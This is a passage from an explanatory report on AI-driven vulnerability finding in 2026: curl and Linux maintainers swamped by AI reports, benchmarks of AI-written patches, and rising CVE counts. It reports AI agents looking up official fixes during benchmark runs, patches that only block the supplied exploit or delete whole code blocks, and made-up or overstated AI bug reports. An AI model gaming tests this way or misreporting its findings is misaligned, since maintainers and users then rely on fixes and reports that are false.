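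On 24 November, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 27 November to deal with it. An agency that waited until the deadline would have been exposed for eight days after the first known attack. The same day that CISA listed the flaw, the security firm Searchlight Cyber published a technical account of how to exploit it on standard Drupal sites. The attacks had begun five days earlier, so the first attackers hadn't needed its account.

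The attackers may have worked from the fix, since Drupal's code is public. Drupal's advisory rated exploitation as complex, but somebody exploited the flaw within about a day. This speed doesn't prove they used AI, because a skilled person can also recognise a missing check in a short list of changes. Java4Shell, published a day before the Drupal fixes, still had no confirmed break-in at the end of the month, perhaps because each exploit has to suit a particular application.

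The case also shows a weakness in VulnCheck's measure of speed. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-132165* (2026) dates the CVE record to 26 November, eight days after the fix and a week after the first attacks. The measure therefore counts the flaw as exploited before publication, along with true zero-days, although a careful administrator could have installed the fix before the attacks began. The 23% in the table probably includes other cases like this.

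The report from Anthropic's scanner led to Drupal's fix, and attackers probably learned from the fix how to exploit the bug. Administrators had about a day's head start, which helped only those who installed the fix almost immediately. Critics could argue that Drupal's users would have been safer if Anthropic had never looked. But Kevin Gervot and Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber found the same bug independently after the scanner had reported it. If an attacker had found it first, every site would have been open to attack with no update available.

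On 26 November, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хакеры начали захватывать сайты на Drupal. Уязвимость нашли в штатном установщике системы* that the first patch was incomplete and that Drupal had released another update.

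## How Linux and curl handle AI-generated reports

Before Drupal's developers could fix the installer flaw, someone had to read the scanner's report, confirm it and decide how serious the flaw was. Even incorrect reports take this kind of work. The open-source projects curl and the Linux kernel show how much of it AI has created and what maintainers have tried in response.

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and printers use it, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are about 30 billion copies. The kernel is the central part of Linux, which divides a computer's memory, processor and devices among the programs running on it. It has more than 40 million lines of code, and different maintainers look after different parts.

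### Made-up reports

For more than six years, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. Then chatbots made it possible to write a convincing report in a minute without knowing whether the flaw existed. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one such report. The function named in the report did not exist, and the crash and the debugging session that supposedly recorded it were made up. In May 2025, Stenberg began banning people who sent such reports. He had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help, according to a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

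By September 2025, curl was getting three or four reports a week. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how its seven-person security team needed anywhere from hours to several days to assess each one. Only a small fraction turned out to be vulnerabilities.

curl stopped paying rewards at the start of February 2026 and moved its reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub. It went back on 1 March, still without rewards, because GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish the reports it had rejected. The number of reports had dropped substantially in between, according to Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026). But both changes happened at once, so it's unclear which of them put people off.

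### Better reports, and more of them

The reports that arrived from March onwards were different. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. The team was confirming 15% or 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the made-up reports. One Thursday in May, it received 18 reports within 24 hours, about as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared by October, and that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI.

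Better models are a more likely cause of the trend than the end of the rewards, which may have discouraged the worst senders but doesn't explain why the volume of reports rose without them. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones. A maintainer can close a report on seeing that the function it describes doesn't exist. If a report may be right, someone has to confirm the flaw, patch it, find out which version introduced it, write an advisory and correspond with the finder. According to Stenberg's slides, assessment alone takes hours to days per report. Reports are often repetitive and hundreds of lines long, and several people may report the same flaw because they use the same tools. In May, handling reports took up almost all of Stenberg's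 working days. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) mentions that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time.

The slides also quote an estimate from the firm Contrast Security. Scanning a business application of 1.8 million lines cost $315 in model fees and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much, not counting the cost of fixes. The half hour is an assumption, but curl's experience suggests it is too low for findings that turn out to be real.

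By 17 November, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to the blog archive *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. The project's all-time total was 215 in early September, so roughly a third of curl's known vulnerabilities were confirmed in 2026. Stenberg thinks a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81.

Nearly all of the 81 were minor. The exception was curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, which Luna Tong of Anthropic found in September using the company's OSS Scanner. Under rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run code on a machine uploading a file to it. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. In May, Stenberg had called the hype around Claude Mythos Preview "primarily marketing" after a scan with the model found about twenty bugs but only one minor vulnerability.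 The September find weakens his case, though Anthropic doesn't seem to disclose which model the scanner uses.

### What the rejected findings were

Curl's maintainers joined the scanner programme because of the high-severity flaw. On 5 November they received one email with 45 alleged vulnerabilities, plus 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and one as medium.

Four days later, VulnCheck counted 34 of these reports on curl's public tracker. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. They had not yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck thought this cast doubt on Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2%.

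According to the final count in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 findings were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. In that last case, curl's code was correct, and the scanner's proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real defect, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The first figure is close to Anthropic's 94.2%, but the second is what matters to someone deciding whether to install an urgent update. Among ordinary reports to curl earlier in the year, about 43% described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Other searches had similar results. In June a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week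 on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. When Stenberg sent his email of 12 June 2026, the team was treating one of them as a vulnerability.

Models often find a strange combination of curl's options that does something undocumented. No application may be likely to use that combination, or it may fail every time, so that any developer who tried it would notice at once. A model can detect from the code that the behaviour is wrong, but it has less information about how people use the software. The overlong user name that only the machine's owner can enter is another example of this problem.

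The 11% also depends on what curl counts as a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently raised their requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so they might have accepted more of the 45 a year earlier. Overworked maintainers have a reason to be stricter, because each confirmed vulnerability means an advisory, a CVE record and work for everyone who distributes curl. But they can't dismiss all minor flaws, because the CVE programme has an appeals process, and if curl refuses a number for a real vulnerability, someone else can issue one.

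### How Linux counts

The kernel's developers also issue their own CVE numbers, but they use different criteria. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, explains in a post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) that the developers argue almost any kernel bug that can affect a running system could be a vulnerability, and so they have given numbers to thousands of bugs. If curl followed the same rule, it might have issued as many as 41 numbers for the scanner's findings instead of five. Comparing the two projects' CVE totals therefore gives very little indication of which has the safer code.

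For much of the Linux 6.x series, each release fixed about 500 CVEs. The number passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2, according to figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions, in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. The kernel's CVE numbering policy makes all these totals high, but it would explain the increase only if the developers had also begun to apply it more broadly. Tom's Hardware attributes the rise mainly to people searching old code with AI, and adds that many of the findings are minor flaws in obscure device drivers.

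Kernel maintainers receive large numbers of patches as well as reports. "We are completely overwhelmed," wrote the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski, who handled 648 patches intended for Linux 7.3. He estimated that between a third and a half of them were low-priority fixes, clean-ups and clarifications driven by AI.

The first test version of the next release, 7.4, was the largest in the kernel's history. Each first test version follows a merge window, about two weeks in which Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, accepts new code. The record is poor evidence of an AI flood, because much of the size came from automated updates with Coccinelle, a tool that makes the same change throughout the code according to a fixed rule.

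A week later, on 8 November, Torvalds released the second test version and wrote that AI fixes had again driven much of the work. He also passed on news from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. BPF developers were now fixing bugs faster than new reports came in. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we *may* be starting to see the tide starting to turn", and warning that most other areas hadn't reached that point.

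Three days after Torvalds's message, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reported that Lorenzo Stoakes was giving up review work because there were too many poor AI patches and too few people to review them. He said such patches made up about half of what he saw, "if not more", and he expected the problem to get worse.

Both men can be right. They work on different parts of the kernel, and Torvalds sees the fixes that have passed review. A reviewer also reads the patches that fail, which take up time but don't appear in the finished version. Clearing a subsystem's backlog of bugs could therefore still exhaust its reviewers.

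### Backporting

Developers usually make a fix on the main branch, the copy of the code that will become the next version, but most users run older releases. After a maintainer accepts the fix, developers still have to copy it into older supported releases, which is called backporting.

Suppose the developers of the user-name program are working on version 5 and still support versions 3 and 4. One of them adds the missing length check to the main branch. Someone then has to remember that versions 3 and 4 have the same flaw, copy the check into each, test both and publish two updates. In version 3, the login code may be in a different file, or the buffer may hold 64 bytes instead of 32, so the fix has to be adapted. If nobody updates version 3, its users stay exposed even though the project considers the flaw fixed.

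Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched open-source projects for fixes missing from the latest release. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he says he has found thousands, some for serious vulnerabilities in well-known projects, but he doesn't say how many of the projects have confirmed his findings. The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, because the change often mentioned the security advisory by number. Backporting gets neglected because it is mostly manual and only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects use a label to trigger automatic backports, but people forget to add it or the automation fails.

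These gaps help attackers because the public fix reveals a flaw, but users of the release have no update for it. Searching for the gaps used to be very hard, but Nisimi now scans for them continuously, and an attacker could do the same. As AI finds more flaws, there are also more fixes to copy, so forgetting the same share of them leaves more gaps.

Linux distributions backport many fixes because they support older kernels for years. In September 2026 Canonical announced that it was moving its kernel updates to a single two-week cycle to keep up with the number of CVEs. A new kernel version appears every nine or ten weeks, so 1,500 CVEs per version works out to more than 300 per cycle, though many of them won't affect the older kernels or the drivers that Ubuntu includes. Canonical also aims to offer a workaround, such as switching off the affected feature, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's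 disclosure. If no safe workaround exists, it will say so and suggest general precautions. The faster cycle shortens the wait for a finished fix, but engineers must select, adapt and test changes more often.

curl's developers try to make backports less necessary. They avoid changes that would break existing applications, so users can normally move straight to the newest version. Customers who need an older one can pay for backported fixes.

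### Remedies

curl's maintainers use AI themselves. They run AI analysers on their code and have bots review proposed changes, so that they can remove mistakes before a release. This hasn't visibly slowed the flow of reports, though there might have been even more without it. AI could also screen the incoming reports, and two years ago that would have saved a lot of time by catching functions that don't exist. But those reports are now rare. The remaining difficulty is deciding whether a real bug is a vulnerability, and Stenberg finds models bad at this, as human reporters are.

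Projects could also ask finders to send a fix with each report. Many of the 45 scanner findings came with one. Some were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the repair. Even a perfect patch saves less time than one might expect, because the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. Still, curl had dealt with 30 of the 41 real defects within two weeks. In the kernel, the patches were themselves part of the problem, and Kicinski and Stoakes were struggling with them.

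AI-generated reports work much better when the finder stays involved. AISLE, the firm that found the 12 OpenSSL flaws, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person. Its employees have also written several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg has only praised the arrangement, and he credits the skilled people behind the firm's tools. Staying involved takes far more of AISLE's time than sending an automated email, and few finders are likely to do it for a project that pays nothing.

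Money would let curl hire more developers, and Stenberg has asked companies that use it to buy support contracts. His *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would accept vulnerability reports only from paying customers during July 2026. This was a largely unintentional test of companies' interest, and no new customers signed up. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected someone else to pay, since every company gets the same fixes whoever funds them. More funding would take time to help, because new developers have to learn the code before they can judge a report on it.

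During the month-long pause, the maintainers rested, reviewed neglected changes and worked on new features. Nobody knows whether attackers took advantage of it. The maintainers had expected many reports when they reopened on 3 August, but only seven came in the first week, according to Stenberg's email of 8 August 2026, and by then they had confirmed one. The relief was temporary. By late October the team was getting about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's email of 24 October 2026.

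In a more unusual response, curl has since 26 October asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity on its public tracker, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026) hopes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Researchers with AI tools already examine each new fix for omissions as soon as curl announces it, and he would like them to do so before the release. However, attackers can also read about a flaw weeks before most users can get the corrected version, much as they can with a missing backport. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws. The frequent duplicate reports partly support his decision, since such flaws may not stay secret for long anyway.

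In October curl also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, which are proposed changes waiting for review. Many of the AI-assisted pull requests were poor, and Stenberg suspected that some of the senders didn't understand their own changes. The limit applies to everyone, so the maintainers don't have to work out who used AI. It should restrain a person whose agent produces many patches quickly, but it doesn't reduce the total when many people send one patch each.

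## Tests of AI-written patches

Maintainers could more easily keep up with AI-found flaws if AI could also fix them reliably. A model can write a patch for two or three dollars, but how much this helps depends on how often the patch is correct and how much work it takes to check.

### What counts as a correct patch

A correct patch removes the flaw, adds no new one and leaves the program's other behaviour intact. Removing the flaw is harder than it looks, because the person or model writing the patch often has only one example of an attack, and blocking that example might not remove the flaw.

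In the user-name program, the example is a 200-letter name that overflows a 32-byte buffer. A model might make the login page reject names over 100 letters. This blocks the 200-letter name, but a 50-letter name still overflows the buffer. A limit of 32 letters isn't enough either, because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and 20 of them need 60. Even a limit of 32 bytes leaves the flaw in place if the password-reset page copies names into the same buffer without a check. A limit of ten bytes at the point where the program copies the name would stop every attack but lock out customers with longer names. A patch can also create a new vulnerability if its error message displays the rejected name on a web page without filtering it, because an attacker can put a script in the name.

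*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a real case in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates a program into simpler instructions, which another part of mruby runs. When a call passes 15 or more values, the compiler should pack them into a list, but in one kind of assignment it miscounted and left 15 values unpacked. The part that runs the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the location of a list, read the wrong memory and crashed. An AI agent added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was a list.

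The AI-written patch stopped the reported crash, but similar assignments elsewhere still caused the memory error. If the first value was a list, mruby treated it as the whole set of values and silently computed a wrong result. mruby's own developers had instead corrected the count in the compiler.

### The 1Password study

The most widely reported figures come from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, which makes a password manager. They tested two models on six serious flaws in open-source software: Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, and two AI tools, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. All six flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers also chose only flaws whose official fix involved several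 files, functions or code paths. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they wanted severe flaws because people need to fix those quickly and might turn to a model for help.

The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in versions for approved security users. They either wrote a patch in one go, revised it with the help of an automatic check, or explored freely. Each flaw had nine prompts, which differed in style and in how complete and correct their information was. A misleading prompt for the user-name program might place the flaw in the code that sends the reply. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination of flaw, method and prompt, for a total of 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

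The two models then graded the remaining 6,080 patches, including their own, in fresh sessions, and the researchers averaged the grades. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* together give the full breakdown.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and left other behaviour intact | 26.0% |
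| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw | 49.3% |
| Removed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

The last three rows make up the 53.9% that 1Password reported as leaving the flaw, adding another, or both. They add up to slightly less because of rounding. The researchers had expected the models to succeed more than 67% of the time.

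According to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, about 37.5% of the patches that removed the flaw relied on defensive checks instead of eliminating the cause. For example, Spring AI passed user input to a component that could run commands. The proper fix was to switch to a restricted component, but the models often neutralized certain characters in the input instead. Another input might get past that filter.

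When the prompt gave wrong information about the cause or the fix, success fell to about 15%. It's less clear how much correct information helped. TechRadar reported in August that it raised success to 65%, but 1Password's post, which the company updated on 26 October, gives 31% without explaining the difference. The two figures may cover different prompts. A rate of 65% would mean that wrong information caused most of the failures, while 31% would mean that the models usually failed at these repairs even with correct information.

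### The reply from Trail of Bits

Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, replied in September with "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". By Wheeler's summary, the firm objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the researchers used only the default reasoning settings. The firm found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the supplied exploit. This count also left out cases where the model seemed to have used the official fix. Wheeler doesn't explain why the count covers only about half as many patches as 1Password's.

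The 86% and the 26% can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose both sets of results applied to the same 100 patches. About 86 would block the supplied exploit. By 1Password's grades, only 48 would remove the flaw completely: 26 cleanly, 20 with unwanted changes in behaviour and 2 with a new flaw. The other 38 of the 86 would stop the one attack the model had seen but leave another way in, like the login page that rejects only names over 100 letters. The two sets of patches weren't the same, so the 38 is only an illustration.

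Trail of Bits acknowledged that blocking an exploit is not a full repair, so it doesn't offer 86% as a success rate. In the October update, 1Password accepted that its constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce" and suggested testing whether stronger verification would change the results. The company also seems to have narrowed the paper's title, because 山下 (2026), in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, gives a version that refers only to "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities". This version describes the six deliberately difficult flaws better than the original title.

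flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post that cites later pages of the paper, also reports that the grades the models gave matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be between neighbouring categories, but in others the graders missed real defects. The official Linux fix that they used as their answer key contained an error, which the kernel's developers corrected in their next change. Of 783 AI patches for that flaw, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in 24. They also passed many Chrome patches that had only moved the flaw to another part of the code.

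Because the grading was lenient, the true share of clean fixes among these 6,080 patches may be below 26%. Misleading prompts lowered the models' results, so a well-run project with the same models would probably get more than that.

Neither side is neutral. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that the 1Password paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, an open-source repair programme in which Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner. All of the paper's authors had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain, who once worked there too, mainly objects that the paper claims there was little earlier research and overlooks well-known benchmarks.

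### Larger benchmarks

Academic tests cover many more flaws, and their best agents do better than 26%, but they show the same gap between stopping an exploit and repairing a program. PatchBench contains 213 flaws from 32 projects in C and C++. Across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the supplied exploit, but on average the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the exploit in 97.2% of cases and solved 59.2% of the tasks. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's share of solved tasks only to 61.5%.

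The researchers used fuzzing to find other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and a patch counted as a solution only if it stopped those too. It also had to pass the project's own tests and give the right output for harmless inputs, judged against a repair that the researchers had checked by hand. Half of the Codex patches that stopped the exploit but still failed were narrow checks near the crash, as in mruby. Another agent, Buttercup, prevented an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

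Shen and colleagues also tried to keep agents from relying on memory. On an older benchmark of 300 public flaws, about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. The resemblance doesn't prove that the models remembered those patches, because a simple fix such as a length check can only be written in so many ways. For PatchBench, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code so that the old fixes no longer fitted.

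PatchBench also includes only flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. Only 92 of the 300 flaws in the older benchmark were of this kind, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary mix of flaws than they do on PatchBench.

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) used 112 past bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust, without selecting for difficulty in this way. They judged each patch partly by the tests that the original developers had added with their fix. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the exploit in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.0, the figures were 77.7% and 43.8%. Tests that the projects had before the fix caught very little, since 94.6% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them.

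One of their examples shows how a patch can be secure and still wrong. In PHP, the function range() makes a list of numbers between two values, and it crashed if one value was a number and the other an empty list. A strict patch could reject every pair in which either value isn't text. That would stop the crash but break working websites, because PHP deliberately accepts a number together with a digit written as text. The developers' new test covered this combination, which the existing tests had missed.

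Agents do better on flaws that were not chosen for their difficulty. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* tested agents on the 63 flaws planted for the AI Cyber Challenge, which span many projects and types of error. A general-purpose agent correctly fixed 33 of them with a 2025 model, and the best combinations of agent and model fixed about 45 in early 2026. Progress over a longer period is greater, since Google's early attempt to repair crashes found by fuzzing succeeded 15% of the time, though on different bugs (Meta, 2025).

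Some benchmarks are weighted towards easy repairs. *CVE-Bench*, a set of 20 recent flaws in Python projects, leaves out fixes that require major changes, and its creator notes that this favours compact patches. A model's score on *CVE-Bench* would be a poor guide to its score on 1Password's six flaws, and vice versa.

### Patches in real projects

None of these benchmarks tracked patches submitted to real projects, so they can't show how many AI-written patches maintainers accept or later revert. The available evidence comes from scattered cases. OpenSSL used AISLE's fixes for five of 12 flaws, and curl's maintainers often had to rewrite the patches that came with Anthropic's scanner reports. Linux kernel reviewers complain about the number of poor AI patches, but many other AI patches have passed review.

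Human developers also write patches that fail. The faulty Linux fix in 1Password's answer key came from the kernel's own developers. In another case from the paper, cited by flyingpenguin, the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with one that let a visitor crash the server. While building PatchBench, Shen and colleagues found that official security fixes sometimes missed the root cause. 1Password didn't measure a failure rate for human developers, so its study doesn't show whether they would have done much better than 26% on the same six flaws.

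### What a better test would measure

A fairer test would draw flaws at random from a recent period and give them to both agents and experienced developers. It would let the agents run the software, as a sensible team would, but keep them from seeing the official fix. Le and colleagues describe one run in which an agent found the fix on the web and another in which it found a nearly identical change in the project's history. The test would then try many variants of the exploit and compare the program's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

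Such checks make a large difference. About 61% of the Codex patches that stopped the supplied exploit were correct by PatchBench's full standard. The researchers manually reviewed the patches that met this standard and found that only 7.1% still left part of the cause in place. But the checks require a correct repair to compare with, and nobody has one yet for a new flaw. A maintainer can instead compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, though this doesn't work when a correct fix has to change the program's behaviour.

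People therefore still have to review the patches, and a test should measure how long that takes. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written one. Suppose a maintainer needs four hours to write a fix and one hour to judge one. If 26% of AI patches are correct, the maintainer has to judge about four to find a good one, which saves almost no time. If 60% are correct, finding a good one takes less than two hours on average.

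## The time it takes to install patches

After maintainers release a fix, every organisation that runs the software still has to install it. In 2026 these organisations had more than twice as many published flaws to deal with as the year before.

### The number of published flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records published in 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

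The research group Epoch AI publishes monthly totals. These are for every second month, from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*:

| Month | All CVEs, 2025 | All CVEs, 2026 | High or critical, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 3,247 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,922 | 7,748 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

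Judging by CVSS scores, the increase includes serious flaws as well as trivial ones. High and critical flaws made up 41% of the 2025 total and 46% of the total for November 2026. A team that installs every fix for a high or critical flaw would have had 7,995 flaws to consider that month, more than twice the total for all severities in November 2025.

Growth may be slowing, but the evidence is only one month of data. The total rose by only 1% from October to November, after rising by more than 2,000 a month since July. In the first days of December there were about 650 records a day, more than November's average.

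Individual vendors' updates grew too. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and credited AI for the surge, according to The Next Web. Oracle fixed 1,449 that month, up from 309 in July 2025.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

A CVE record doesn't have to state how the flaw was found, so nobody can count AI discoveries from the records alone. VulnCheck's study of the first half of 2026 counted 1,061 flaws found by AI, equal to only about 3% of the records from that period. But according to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register in November that AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing".

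VulnCheck's evidence for a larger share comes partly from comparing suppliers. In May, VulnCheck reported that CVEs from the Apache Software Foundation, which takes part in Project Glasswing, had risen by more than 170%. It also looked for researchers who had described using AI, such as Naveen Sunkavally, who used it to help find a flaw in Apache's messaging software ActiveMQ. Such cases show that AI contributed to the rise, but not how much of the rise it accounts for.

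An older forecast allows a rough estimate of AI's share. In February 2026, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expected about 60,000 CVEs for the year, or 5,000 a month, and gave a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. Epoch counted about 106,000 from January to November, 51,000 more than expected, so the excess is a little under half the total. For November alone it is about 71%. If AI accounts for most of the excess, Bressers's "majority" is about right for the autumn but too high for the year. The calculation leaves out any flaws that researchers found with AI but would once have found by hand.

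The timing of the rise also suggests that AI contributed. To exclude unreliable submissions, Epoch AI looked at 21 large vendors and open-source organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. In June, these organisations published over 3.5 times as many high and critical CVEs as in their busiest month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Across all organisations, Epoch's monthly figures show an increase of only about 1.4 times. The early rise was therefore concentrated in large organisations, several of which had early access to Mythos Preview. This concentration is better evidence of AI's effect than the overall total, though Epoch notes that the publicity may also have led more people to look for bugs.

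Other changes also added to the count. GitHub and VulnCheck expanded their cataloguing and filled in old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained attention, and that there is more software. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fitted a statistical model to the monthly counts since 2017 and found that growth had already sped up in October 2022, before AI tools could have had much effect. That earlier growth took about three years to double the monthly count, but the count then quadrupled between January and November 2026.

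### The vulnerability database cuts back

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, could not keep up, so on 15 April 2026 it limited its analysis to flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that an executive order classes as critical. It marks everything else "Not Scheduled". According to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, most CVEs published after 1 March will therefore get neither a severity rating nor a list of affected products from NIST.

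Companies use scanning tools that compare the product list with an inventory of their own software. If the record for the user-name flaw mentions only "older releases" in its description, a person can work out that version 3 is affected, but a scanner may report nothing. The company then doesn't know that it has anything to install.

Sonatype sells vulnerability data, so it benefits when the free database gets worse. The loss of scores is also smaller than Sonatype's warning suggests. Epoch's data use the score from whoever issued the CVE number, or a third party's score if the issuer gave none, and only about 9% of CVEs in November had no score. But the issuer is typically the vendor, which may prefer to rate flaws in its own products leniently.

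### How long organisations take

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. For the first time in the study's 19 years, exploiting a vulnerability overtook using stolen passwords as the most common way into a network, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

CISA's Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring drew on the same study in a blog post urging organisations to "patch smarter, not harder". CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes their figures. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. CISO Platform adds that the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and that the median organisation had 16 of these flaws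 to deal with, up from 11.

The security firm Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of individual machines. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts each flaw on each machine as one instance and reports that 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. But the median time from detecting an instance to closing it was nine days, the same as before.

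These figures probably differ from Verizon's 26% and 43 days because they measure different things. An organisation has fully fixed a flaw only when it has updated every affected machine. Suppose an organisation has 15 affected machines, each with a 91% chance of eventually getting the update. If the chances were independent, all 15 would get it only 24% of the time (0.91 to the power of 15). Most machines can therefore get a fix within days while most organisations still have at least one vulnerable machine. An attacker may need only one, perhaps a forgotten server or a machine that staff are reluctant to restart.

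Organisations closed more instances in 2025 than in any previous year, but they fell behind because the number of instances had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Some of that growth may come from Qualys monitoring more machines. The study suggests there may be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on people to review, schedule and approve each change. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair, which Qualys sells, can close the gap. A fixed limit is hard to reconcile with the firm's own data, since organisations got faster in 2023 and 2024 before slowing in 2025.

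Faster installation also can't prevent every attack. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that attackers knew about half of the most serious exploited flaws of the previous four years before a patch existed.

All these data end in 2025, when organisations published about 4,000 CVEs a month. The slowdown in patching therefore began before the surge in AI-found flaws, and the effect of the surge will appear only in later editions.

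### A team that falls behind

Suppose a company's security team can install 200 fixes a month and 400 arrive. If *a* is the number arriving each month and *c* the number the team can install, the backlog after *n* months is

(*a* − *c*) × *n* = (400 − 200) × 12 = 2,400

after a year. If the team works through the fixes in order of arrival, a fix that comes in at the end of the year waits another 12 months for its turn. Hiring enough people to install 300 a month would halve the growth of the backlog but not stop it. Some companies can afford to go further. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*.

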